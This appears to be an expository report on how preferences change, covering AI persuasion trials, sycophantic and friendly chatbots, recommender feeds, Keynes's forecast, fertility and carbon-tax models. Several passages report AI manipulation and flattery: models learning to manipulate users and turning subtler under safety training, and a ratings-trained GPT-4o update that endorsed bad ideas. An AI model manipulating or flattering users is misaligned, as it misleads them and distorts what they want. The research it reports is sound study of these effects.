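| What changed | How far | How fast | How it could happen with fixed preferences |
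|---|---|---|---|
| Brand choices after moving state | 40% of the gap outlasts the move | More than 20 years for half of that to close | Shoppers know their old brand better |
| East and West German views of the state | A gap remains after 27 years | One to two generations, or longer | The two populations already differed |
| Births in Brazil | 5% lower chance of a birth each year | Only after the signal arrives | Serials change beliefs about small families |
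| Indian women's acceptance of beating | Down by 0.16 of six situations | Within about seven months | Women learn what to tell interviewers |
| Contributions when there is a bonus | About a third of the effect of social motives disappears with the small bonus, and about three quarters with the large one | At once | A paid contribution means something different |
| Lottery winners' politics | Little change beyond inheritance tax | Observed years after the win | Winners have more to lose |

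The speed of an effect is a clue to whether preferences have changed. When a shopper moves to another state, her purchases adjust immediately to the products and prices in local shops, but the influence of her past takes decades to fade. An effect that appears in full within months, as in India, is therefore more likely to reflect new information or new ideas about what to say than new preferences. This is only a presumption, because people sometimes come to like something at once. But the two clearest cases of lasting preferences, in American supermarkets and in East Germany, took years of daily experience to form and are taking at least as long to fade. This fits Bowles's view that people acquire most preferences as they acquire an accent, without choosing them, and that deliberate persuasion is often no more powerful than ordinary experience.

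Shallow tastes sometimes last longer than deep values. People have kept preferring one mayonnaise over another for decades, while Brazilian families changed their minds within a generation about how many children to have. Whether a preference lasts may depend less on how deep it is than on whether people keep practising it and whether those around them share it.

A study that separated changed tastes from changed circumstances would have to combine features that researchers have so far mostly used one at a time. For cable television, researchers would assign the service to villages by lottery and give the other villages the same facts about contraception, schooling and women's earnings in a less entertaining form. They would record what families spend on their daughters as well as what families tell interviewers. They would also follow women who later moved to places without cable and compare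 them with neighbours there who had never had it. If the women who had moved still treated their daughters differently after ten years, at the same income and with the same information, a change in preferences would be the most likely explanation.

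## How far AI systems change what people want

Researchers can randomly assign chatbots much more easily than cable television, and they have now done so with tens of thousands of people, but the studies have not all measured the same thing. Suppose Priya opposed a congestion charge until she discussed it with a chatbot, and now she supports it. She may have a new opinion because the chatbot told her that such charges reduce asthma. Her value priorities may have shifted, so that she gives other people's health more weight relative to her own convenience. Or she may want something different for herself, because she no longer enjoys driving. Only the last two require a change in θ, and either change could last anywhere from an hour to the rest of her life.

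### Opinions

AI systems now change opinions in text conversations more effectively than expert humans do. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI systems moved people about 13 points towards the policy, while elite competitive debaters moved them 8 points and ordinary members of the public 5.

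The AI systems' advantage in persuasion seems to come from how much information they give. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and people could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up. So the AI systems probably changed people's beliefs about the policies, accurately or not, more than they changed what people wanted policies to achieve.

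Most of the change wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the effect of the AI systems had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had any detectable effect. In a separate experiment, people who talked to an AI system gave Save the Children 21p more of a £1 bonus than the control group did, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave 7p more. About four and a half months later, neither conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation. If the conversations had made people care more about children in need, some of the extra giving should have lasted.

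Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment in which short conversations with an AI system reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months.

Outside experiments, few people have a conversation in order to be persuaded. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a more natural situation with 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The others used an unmodified chatbot, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

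Openness probably does not explain this gap. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that showing people a chatbot's persuasive instructions beforehand made it less persuasive on all 60 policy issues in the experiment. A more likely reason is that a covert persuader has to wait for its subject to come up, while an open one has the user's attention for a whole conversation. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. The result is therefore more reassuring about subjects people seldom raise with a chatbot than about those they may raise every day, such as work, health or marriage.

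In two survey experiments with 19,145 people, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Yet Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) finds no evidence of such persuasion outside studies, although every campaign could use it. The same bottleneck may explain both findings, if the hard part is getting voters to talk to a model.

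It is less clear whether AI systems also entrench opinions. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI left people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, and never more confident, even when the AI had instructions to strengthen those views. But *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a flattering chatbot made people's political views more extreme.

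### Value priorities

A value such as achievement or loyalty affects many decisions, so changing it could matter more than changing an opinion about a single policy. Two experiments from 2026 suggest very different durations for such changes.

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, asked 124 people to judge whether a harmful act would be appropriate in each of 20 moral dilemmas. A week later, everyone discussed the dilemmas with a chatbot and judged them again. Half talked with a deontological chatbot, which reasoned from moral rules, and half with a utilitarian one, which reasoned from total well-being. Two weeks after that, everyone judged the dilemmas a third time, without a chatbot.

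The researchers scored each person's two inclinations separately. Let A be the share of harmful acts that she rejects when the harm serves no greater good, and B the share that she rejects when it prevents something worse. Then

U = A − B and D = B / (1 − U)

The utilitarian score U is high if the consequences change a person's answer. The deontological score D is high if she rejects harm whenever the consequences don't determine her answer. Someone with A at 0.9 and B at 0.6 has a U of 0.3 and a D of 0.86.

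Each chatbot strengthened only the moral inclination it reasoned from. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the principles.

In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to advise strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when one's partner likes the current city, and to fill in a values questionnaire after each. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were instructed to help them think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations. Compared with reading the summary,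 talking to a chatbot shifted people's priorities by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations towards personal goals, especially status and success, and away from tradition and concern for others. The shift had disappeared by the third dilemma, which everyone faced without a chatbot.

| | Lyu and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the chatbot did | Reasoned from one moral theory | Raised considerations on both sides |
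| Amount of conversation | About 49 exchanges per person, on 20 dilemmas | Up to ten minutes, on one dilemma |
| Test for a lasting effect | The same 20 dilemmas, two weeks later | A new dilemma and new questions, minutes later |
| What was left | 59% and 74% of the gaps between groups | Nothing detectable |

The chatbots' behaviour probably explains part of the contrast. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and others in which five minutes with a chatbot that tried to change people's moral judgments changed them for two weeks, while neutral conversations had no effect. People can remember an argument and use it again. A neutral conversation may only bring some considerations to mind for a while, much as quoting a survival rate makes a treatment look better, and that need not change θ.

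The tests also differed. Lyu and colleagues repeated the same 20 dilemmas two weeks later, so people could have given the answers they remembered, whatever had happened to their values. Adding new dilemmas to the last session would have shown whether people's outlook had changed beyond those 20 cases. Lyu and colleagues do report that, in a second experiment, the change in moral inclinations carried over to judgments of contested policies, which is harder to explain by memory. Rahman and colleagues used a stricter test, in which nobody saw the same dilemma or question twice.

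Even a ten-minute shift in what people want can matter, because they often consult a chatbot just before making a decision. Someone who accepts a job in another city during the conversation can't easily undo that decision when her priorities return to normal.

### Wants

In the trials that come closest to measuring θ, researchers ask people whom they would turn to. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial, run with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers assigned each person to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the 28 days, they asked people whether they would choose an AI system for talking about personal issues and, separately, whether they would choose a human.

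| Assigned topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Free choice | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Interest in AI rose by 12.8 points more in the personal group than in the non-personal one. Both groups used ChatGPT every day, so familiarity with it doesn't explain the difference.

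Using an AI system may change what people choose by giving them new information, without changing their tastes. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people spend five minutes discussing an emotional experience with either a chatbot or a stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of the chatbot group said they would choose AI the next time, compared with 45.5% of the stranger group. The chatbot group also rated the chatbot as much more supportive than they had expected. Perhaps they had always wanted a patient listener who wouldn't judge them and had just discovered that a chatbot could be one. On Stigler and Becker's account, even the falling interest in human listeners would be possible with fixed tastes, because people buy less of an old product when they find a good substitute.

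Ibrahim and colleagues compared chatbots that differed only in how much they agreed with people. For three weeks, 1,364 Americans discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one or a challenging one, or had no chatbot. Most people still preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the sycophantic chatbot than with the neutral one. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70), although they spent as much time with other people. They may have wanted the same things from their friends as before but judged them more strictly, much as richer households give a higher figure for a "good" income.

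Psychologists distinguish liking an experience from wanting to repeat it. The two usually go together, but an addict can go on wanting a drug that gives less and less pleasure. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, measured both liking and wanting in 2,028 British adults who talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They controlled its friendliness with a steering vector, a pattern added to or subtracted from a model's internal activity to strengthen or weaken a trait. The friendliest version joked, said it had feelings and showed interest in the user, while the most distant was cold and formal.

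People's liking for the friendly versions faded with use. They rated these versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Their wanting did not fade, as users of the friendly versions were about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew over the month. At the end, they were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship. In a parallel trial, a single conversation had no detectable effect on that interest a month later, so repeated use seems to be necessary.

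This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can change what people want. People rated the friendly versions no more helpful than the distant ones, so they had not simply discovered a more useful product. Their interest also did not decline as they found the friendly versions less engaging, which suggests they had not just discovered good company. However, they still found the friendly versions slightly more engaging than the distant ones at the end.

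Kirk and colleagues also report that 23.0% of individuals came to want the chatbot more while liking it less. That figure alone means little, because a quarter of people would show this pattern if their liking and wanting each rose or fell at random. Comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative, since about one more person showed the pattern for every 23 who used a friendly version instead of a distant one. When the conversations were also about emotional topics, there was about one more for every 11.

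Nearly all these results come from self-reports. In the one test of behaviour, people could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end of the month. About 44% did so, and the odds were twice as high as among people who had met the chatbot only once. But on average, people were no more likely to say goodbye to a friendly version than to a distant one.

A split between liking and wanting complicates value learning. A system that learns from ratings after each conversation would track liking, while one that learns from how often people come back would track wanting. The two systems could reach different estimates of the same person's θ after that person has spent a month with a friendly chatbot.

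The trials found few wider effects. Kirk and colleagues detected no effect of the chatbot's friendliness on emotional or social health. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a companion report on the 28-day trial, found no significant effect of the assigned conditions on outcomes such as emotional dependence. People who chose to use the chatbot more did fare worse. The extra use may have harmed them, or they may have used it more because they were already struggling. A year-long survey of more than 2,000 adults, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, gives some support to both explanations. More chatbot use predicted later isolation on one measure, and feeling less connected, a separate measure, predicted more chatbot use later.

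### Influence that nobody intended

In these trials, researchers chose how the chatbots would behave. In theory, a commercial system trained on people's responses can come to influence its users without anyone choosing that, as happened to Bob. Recommenders have been trained this way the longest, so they have the longest real-world record.

In 2020, Andrew Guess and colleagues moved a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months around the US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes didn't detectably change. In 2023, Germain Gauthier and colleagues ran a seven-week experiment on X that switched some users from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one and others the opposite way. Switching the algorithm off had little effect. Switching it on moved some opinions in a conservative direction, for example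 on the war in Ukraine, and led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the algorithmic feed. An experiment that only switches the algorithm off can therefore miss the influence it has already had. Neither experiment shows whether anyone at the companies intended the effects.

Both experiments measured opinions. The best field evidence on wants comes from Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, who paid people to spend less time on social media and similar apps for three weeks. After the payments stopped, participants still used the apps less than a control group did, as one would expect if using an app builds the desire to use it. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of the time people spend on social media. They did not isolate the recommender's effect, though, and an app can be habit-forming without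 one. Carroll and colleagues found that recommenders shifted tastes, but only in simulation.

Williams and Carroll's 2024 experiments, in which language models learned to manipulate users, also used only simulated users. Further safety training, or filtering the training data with a second model, reduced manipulation in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, trained with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users in a small preliminary test had liked the updated model, but it flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas so readily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened the reward signal that had been limiting flattery.

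Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots without labels, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one to continue with, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. They chose it because it was easy to talk to and seemed to understand them, not because its advice was more useful. Kirk and colleagues found that friendly chatbots appeal most in the first session, and developers usually collect ratings on single conversations. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that they became friendlier by about one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model was about halfway between neutral and the moderate friendliness that produced the most attachment in their trial.

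There is evidence for each step by which training AI systems could change what people want. People prefer agreeable chatbots after brief use, developers train on those preferences, and using such a chatbot for weeks changes what people say they want. But nobody has traced all the steps in one system, and the last step may not affect training. Flattery wins approval immediately, so a company that trains on ratings of single answers would get a flattering model even if flattery had no later effect on anyone. The change in wants would then be a side effect, and Farquhar and colleagues' remedy, which removes the system's incentive to change what people want, would not prevent it. That remedy would help more if a company rewarded its models for bringing users back.

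### A trial of changed wants

None of these trials measures the trade-offs people are willing to make after they have used an AI system for a long time and no longer have access to it, while controlling for what they have learned about it. Most lasted a month or less. Hackenburg and colleagues followed people for longer, but only after brief conversations.

A better trial would last a year and compare four groups.

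| Group | What people get | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An assistant trained on users' immediate ratings | Shows the effect of a typical product |
| 2 | The same assistant without that training | Shows how much of the effect comes from the training |
| 3 | Regular demonstrations of the first assistant, and the facts it gives its users | Shows how much comes from information |
| 4 | None of these | Shows how wants drift anyway |

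Researchers would ask everyone to choose between cash and options such as an hour with an AI companion, dinner with a friend or an evening class. They would carry out one choice at random, so that people had a reason to answer honestly. They would do this at the start, at the end of the year, and again after six months in which nobody had the assistant. They would also ask how good people expected each option to be, and how much they enjoyed it afterwards.

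The question about expectations helps separate changes in what people want from changes in what they believe. As a rough model, let w = θq, where w is the most a person will pay for an hour with the companion, q is how good she expects it to be, and θ is what each point of quality is worth to her. Suppose w is £10 and q is 5 at first, so θ is £2. If a year later w is £12 and q is 6, θ is still £2, and she has only learned that the companion is better than she thought. If w is instead £15, with q still at 6, θ has risen to £2.50.

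For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% significance threshold, a trial needs 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1², or about 1,570 people per group. Because people influence what others want, researchers should assign whole workplaces or student halls to a group. If each workplace or hall has 20 participants, with a correlation of 0.02 between them, the required sample grows by 38%. Allowing for 30% of people to drop out, each group needs about 3,100 people at the start, so a trial with four groups needs about 12,400.

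Chen and colleagues recruited more people than that, but for surveys rather than a year and a half of participation. Keeping groups 3 and 4 away from other chatbots for that long would be harder. If many of them used one anyway, the trial would underestimate the assistant's effect. If group 1 still paid more for AI companionship of the same expected quality six months after losing the assistant, and group 2 did not, the training would be the most likely cause.

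## Long-range forecasts that held wants fixed

A trial can follow people for a year or two, but some forecasters have to predict what people will do in fifty or a hundred years. Most have assumed that people's wants will stay the same. Enough time has passed to check several of these forecasts, and some were badly wrong. It is harder to tell whether they failed because preferences changed or because the forecaster misjudged preferences that stayed the same.

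### Keynes's fifteen-hour week

Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* reprints Keynes's 1930 essay about life a hundred years ahead, along with replies from sixteen economists. Keynes predicted that living standards in "progressive countries" would rise four- to eightfold and that people might work 15 hours a week. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever other people have, and relative ones, which we feel only if satisfying them lifts us above others. He granted that relative needs might have no limit, but thought growth could soon satisfy the absolute ones, and that people would then prefer to spend their energy on other things. He thought they might still work 15 hours mainly because most people would need some work to be content.

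Keynes expected some wants to change. He thought morals would change so much that people would regard the love of money for its own sake as a kind of illness. But he assumed that the income people need to feel comfortable would not keep rising with their earnings.

Crafts (2021), in *The 15-Hour Week*, compared the forecast with British records.

| | 1931 | 2011 | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
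| Income per head (1931 = 100) | 100 | 515 | 400–800 |
| Hours of paid work a year | 2,417 | 1,641 | 780 |
| Waking hours a week outside paid work | 65.5 | 80.4 | 97 |

Economists often say that Keynes was right about growth and wrong about leisure. Income reached the range he forecast partly because people did not cut their hours as he expected. If the British had worked 780 hours in 2011 and produced as much per hour as they actually did, their income would have been only about 2.4 times its 1931 level.

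Crafts defends Keynes by counting leisure over a whole life. A man of 20 could expect about 173,000 waking hours outside paid work in 1931 and 277,000 in 2011, an increase of 60%. Crafts estimates that a 15-hour week with retirement at 65 would have meant an increase of about 51%, given the life expectancy experts forecast in the 1930s. On this measure, people have gained more leisure than Keynes would have predicted.

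However, two thirds of the gain comes in retirement, and most of the extra retirement comes from living longer, which isn't a choice of leisure over income. A more informative measure is the share of his adult waking hours a man could expect to spend in paid work. By Crafts's figures, this fell from 37% to 20%, whereas the lifetime version of Keynes's forecast implies 13%. So Keynes was right about the direction but still overestimated the shift to leisure.

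Longer retirement also helps explain, without any change in tastes, why hours fell so slowly. Crafts considers a man of 55 who will retire at 65 on two thirds of his final salary. Going half-time costs him five years' pay over the decade, plus a third of a year's pay for every year he draws his pension. His total loss rises from 8.8 years' pay with the 1931 life expectancy at 65 of 11.4 years to 11 years' pay with the 2011 figure of 18.3 years.

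### Two histories of the same working week

A small model helps to compare the explanations. Let w be a worker's hourly wage and h the hours she works each week, out of 112 waking hours. Let γ be her felt need, the weekly income she thinks she can't do without, and let a be the weight she gives to free time, between 0 and 1. Together, a and γ make up her θ. She chooses h to maximise

(1 − a)·ln(wh − γ) + a·ln(112 − h)

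The logarithms mean that each extra unit of income or free time adds less than the one before. She works until the pay for another hour is worth exactly as much to her as the free time she would lose:

(1 − a)·w / (wh − γ) = a / (112 − h)

Solving for h gives

h = 112(1 − a) + aγ/w

A higher wage makes her richer, which is a reason to work less, but it also raises the pay she gives up for each free hour, which is a reason to work more. If γ is 0, these two effects cancel and her hours never change. If γ is positive, her hours fall because a higher wage lets her meet her felt need in less time.

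The wages in the next table are illustrative. The rise from 1 to 5 roughly matches the growth in British income per head, although hourly pay must have risen faster because hours fell.

| Preferences | Hours at wage 1 | Hours at wage 5 | Hours at wage 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, γ stays at 39.2 | 46.5 | 18.3 | 15.6 |
| a = 0.9, γ rises in step with the wage | 46.5 | 46.5 | 46.5 |
| a = 0.9, γ rises from 39.2 to about 113, then stops | 46.5 | 31.6 | 24.0 |
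| a = 0.751, γ stays at 24.8 | 46.5 | 31.6 | 30.2 |

The top row comes close to Keynes's 15 hours. If felt needs rise as fast as wages, hours never fall. Actual British working hours, 46.5 a week in 1931 and 31.6 in 2011, fit both bottom rows. People may have valued free time as highly as the top row assumes but come to need nearly three times as much income, or their preferences may never have changed and they always valued free time less than the top row assumes. A failed forecast therefore does not by itself prove that preferences changed.

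The difference still matters for the next forecast. When the wage reaches 8, people will work 24 hours a week if their felt needs have stopped rising and about 30 if their preferences were fixed all along. Comparing people on different wages in the same year could help show which is true. At a wage of 2.5, half the average, someone with the fixed preferences would work 35 hours, and someone with a felt need of 113 would work 52.

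The data do not fit either prediction neatly. Richard Freeman, one of the economists in Pecchi and Piga's collection, reports that in the late twentieth century Americans with higher hourly pay came to work longer hours than those with lower pay. He suggests that inequality gives people more to gain from getting ahead. This explanation also involves a change in people's circumstances and requires no change in their tastes.

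Gary Becker and Luis Rayo, in the same collection, think Keynes drew the wrong lesson from the English gentlemen around him. These men had income from land and shares, so an hour off cost them little compared with their wealth. The model can include them by subtracting unearned income from γ. With the fixed preferences in the bottom row and a wage of 5, someone with an unearned income of 110 a week will work about 15 hours. People with the same preferences whose high incomes come from their own work would never cut their hours that far.

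Becker and Rayo also argue that people judge what they consume against what they are used to and what their peers have. In the model, γ would then rise with income. But they think evolution made people this way, so the rule by which γ rises is fixed. An economist could describe the rise in γ as a changing preference or as a fixed function of a person's history, and would predict the same hours either way.

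Other explanations also do not require preferences to have changed. Holt (2024), in *A reappraisal of Keynes's "Economic possibilities for our grandchildren"*, summarises six that the economist Jörg Bibow considers plausible: people prefer consumption to leisure, hobbies have become expensive, social position matters more than basic needs, work has become more enjoyable, entrepreneurs keep inventing desirable goods, and inequality leaves many people's basic needs unmet. By contrast, Joseph Stiglitz suggests in Pecchi and Piga's collection that advertising may shape what people value, which could help explain why Americans have moved towards consumption and Europeans towards leisure.

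The strongest evidence that fixed preferences could be enough comes from a longer record. Boppart and Krusell (2016), in *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, find that hours of work per person in 25 countries have fallen by a little under half a percent a year since 1870. They prove that a stable utility function can produce this steady decline if, as wages rise, the effect of being richer slightly outweighs the effect of free time becoming more expensive. Hours per person held steady in the post-war United States, but only because more people took jobs while hours per worker kept falling.

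Boppart and Krusell call Keynes "wildly off quantitatively" but right about the direction. British hours fell by about 0.48% a year between 1931 and 2011, and at that rate the 15-hour week would arrive around 2165. The decline doesn't prove that preferences were stable for 150 years, since felt needs that rose at the right speed would produce the same result. A forecaster in 1930 who had extended the trend in hours would have done better than Keynes, without knowing whether preferences were stable.

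### How many children people want

Demographers make long-range forecasts without a utility function. *Accuracy of the U.S. Census Bureau National Population Projections* explains the usual method, which is to divide population change into births, deaths and migration and estimate the probable trend in each. People's wants affect the forecast through births. A demographer who assumes that women will go on having as many children as they do now also assumes that neither their wishes nor their circumstances will change in a way that affects this number.

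American experts in the 1930s, when birth rates were low, assumed that the number of children people wanted would stay the same. According to The Society Pages, they expected slow growth and a rapidly ageing population, and the baby boom proved them wrong. Fertility rose from a little over two children per woman in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in the late 1950s.

People's ideal family size changed too, but less. In Gallup's polls, the share of Americans who thought three or more children was ideal rose from 64% in 1936 to 77% in 1945. Since most people already favoured larger families during the Depression, part of the boom probably came from couples who could now afford the children they wanted. The later fall in births looks more like a change in what people wanted, because the share favouring three or more children dropped from 70% in 1967 to 52% in 1971. But Gallup asked about the ideal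 family, and a person's answer may reflect worries about overpopulation more than what she wants for herself.

Population totals can hide such mistakes for decades, because errors in different countries partly cancel out and many of the people who will be alive in thirty years have already been born. Forecasts of world population made since 1957 missed the figure for 2000 by only 2.6% on average. Forecasts for single countries were much less accurate. The National Academies' *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) puts their average error for the year 2000 at 18% in a forecast from 1972 and 4% in one from 1994, with some countries off by more than 50%.

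Over a century, even a small error in the assumed fertility rate becomes a large error in projected population. Chamie (2026), in *Historic Low Fertility Rate in the United States*, reports a record low of 1.6 births per woman. A population needs about 2.1 to replace itself. At 1.6, without migration, each generation would be about 76% as large as the one before, and the third would be 58% as large as the first.

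Forecasters have often expected low fertility to recover. *Resilience* compares successive projections with actual outcomes and finds that fertility in Finland was still falling, at 1.32 births per woman, when demographers had expected a rebound. In the United Arab Emirates, fertility fell from 1.79 to 1.33 between 2010 and 2019, and later data put it below the 2040 level in projections made from 2010 to 2017.

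In 2024, the United Nations expected world population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. In August 2026, Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the peak at 9 billion in 2056, according to the Chinese outlet Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026). They found that fertility was still trending downwards in 219 countries and territories and had not clearly stabilised in any.

A rebound in birth rates is a reasonable forecast if people still want two children and are only waiting to have them. In surveys from the early 2000s, people in rich countries still said they wanted at least two, though they were having fewer. Suppose couples in some country want 2.2 children on average and have 2.0, and twenty years later couples there have 1.6. The later couples may want only 1.8, which leaves the same shortfall of 0.2. Or they may still want 2.2 and fall short by 0.6 because housing is expensive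 or they met late.

If couples are falling further short of the number of children they want, cheaper housing could close much of the gap, but it would do little if couples want fewer children. Birth records alone can't show which of these has happened. Asking people what they want can also mislead, because a couple who have given up on a second child may come to say that one is ideal. A real change in wants may also have causes that a demographer's model leaves out, such as Brazil's soap operas.

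### Carbon taxes, cities and diets

Economists who model climate policy also look a century ahead, and they usually keep the same utility function throughout. Mattauch and colleagues examine what happens when a carbon tax changes people's tastes as well as prices. In their model, a consumer buys a clean good and a dirty one, and a number α between 0 and 1 measures how much she appreciates the clean one. In a simple case where both goods cost £1 before tax, she buys them in the ratio

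clean/dirty = (1 + τ)² × α/(1 − α)

where τ is the tax on the dirty good. If α is 0.3 and there is no tax, she buys three clean units for every seven dirty ones.

Suppose the government wants her to buy equal amounts. If her tastes are fixed, this takes a tax of 53%. But the tax may crowd out her concern for the environment, so that each 10 percentage points of tax lower α by 0.01. Reaching the target then takes a tax of 100%. If the government set the tax at 53% without knowing this, she would buy only 77 clean units for every 100 dirty ones. If the tax instead strengthens her concern by the same amount, a tax of 39% is enough.

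There is evidence that carbon prices can either weaken or strengthen people's own motivation to cut emissions. Mattauch and colleagues cite an experiment on food in which a carbon price of £19 a tonne crowded out so much of this motivation that the price would have to rise by as much as £48 to offset the loss. But carbon taxes in Sweden and British Columbia changed behaviour more than an equal rise in petrol prices would have been expected to. Drivers may have come to care more about emissions, or they may have noticed a much-discussed tax more than an ordinary price rise. Either way, a forecaster who relied on how drivers had responded to past prices would have underestimated the tax's effect, an example of what economists call the Lucas critique.

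The evidence on cities concerns tastes that people keep after they move. Mattauch and colleagues cite a finding that Americans who move from a city with good public transport to one built for cars own fewer cars than their new neighbours. In another study, Americans who reached driving age during the 1979 oil crisis were less likely to drive to work in 2000. The second result is better evidence that early experience has a lasting effect, because people don't choose when they reach driving age, while those who move may always have differed from their new neighbours.

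Mattauch and colleagues cite an estimate that a shift towards plant-based eating, in line with standard health guidelines, could cut emissions from food by 29–70% by 2050 and reduce global mortality by 6–10%. These figures show what would happen if people ate differently, but a forecaster would also need to know whether a policy could make people like the new diet.

When the aim is to meet a fixed emissions target, a planner only has to predict what people will buy. Mattauch and colleagues point out that in this case it makes no formal difference whether a policy has changed people's tastes or, as Stigler and Becker would say, only how much they get from the same goods. Judging whether people are better off is harder. In the model, if dirty goods are cheap because the carbon price is too low, a consumer gets more utility if she comes to like dirty goods more. A planner who maximised her utility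 could therefore have a reason to encourage that taste.

Wang, Liao and colleagues (2023) ran into this problem in *Endogenous preference for non-market goods in carbon abatement decision*, which adds changing tastes to DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate. Their utility function includes both market goods and non-market goods, such as clean water and biodiversity, and cutting emissions makes people value the non-market goods more. But market goods become plentiful over the century while non-market goods do not, so a planner could raise measured utility by cutting emissions less, which would leave people with a stronger preference for the plentiful goods. If the effect on tastes were strong enough, the planner would not cut emissions at all.

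Wang and colleagues prevent this by holding tastes fixed while the model finds the best policy. They then update the tastes to match that policy and repeat the process until the answer stops changing, which takes four rounds. The planner therefore responds to the change in tastes but gains nothing by causing it. This is much like Farquhar and colleagues' path-specific objectives for AI systems.

The table shows the results. The social cost of carbon is the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, in dollars.

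| Model | Social cost of carbon, 2020 | Social cost of carbon, 2100 | Warming by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICE, 2016 version | $51 | $370 | 3.30°C |
| With nature growing scarcer and greater damage to it, tastes fixed | $124 | $1,981 | 2.56°C |
| With tastes that respond to policy as well | $139 | $2,331 | 2.50°C |

Changing tastes raise the cost of carbon by 12% in 2020 and 18% in 2100, much less than the changes in the second row. The formula for what people would pay for nature shows why:

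price of nature = α/(1 − α) × (C/E)²

Here α is the weight people give to nature, C is the amount of market goods and E is the amount of nature. If C grows fivefold while E stays the same, the price rises 25-fold. Wang and colleagues assume that eliminating emissions would raise α from 0.10 to 0.12, which raises the price by only another 23%.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this increase in α is a guess, because hardly anyone has measured how climate policy changes what people value. When they try other values for the change, including one in which the policy makes people resent protecting nature, the cost of carbon in 2100 ranges from $1,806 to $2,687.

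The exponent of 2 in the formula, which reflects how poorly market goods make up for lost nature, matters far more. If people accepted market goods more readily and the exponent were 1, the cost in 2100 would fall from $2,331 to $381. This willingness to accept substitutes is also a preference, but the model holds it fixed for the whole century. People who grow up with fewer forests and reefs may miss them less, and a forecaster who expected this would recommend a much lower carbon price. Part of that reduction would come from people no longer wanting nature because earlier generations had destroyed it.

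## Whether future preferences can be forecast

Wang and colleagues had to guess how much climate policy would change what people value, and most forecasters who look decades ahead have no better information. These forecasters can hold preferences fixed, model how preferences change, or describe several sets of values people might come to hold without saying how likely each is.

### The case for holding preferences fixed

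A forecaster who models preference change needs a rule for how preferences change, and a bad rule can make the forecast less accurate than assuming they stay fixed. For example, demographers who expected Finnish birth rates to recover would have been more accurate if they had assumed no change.

Today's preferences may be the best forecast of future ones, even if preferences change, when nobody knows which way they will move. Suppose a population's average θ rises or falls by 0.1 each year, with equal chances. The best single forecast for 25 years from now is today's θ, but its typical error is 0.1 × √25, or 0.5. A forecaster who treats θ as constant ignores this error. It matters to a city choosing between a railway and a motorway, because a city that knew about it might pay extra for a design it could adapt.

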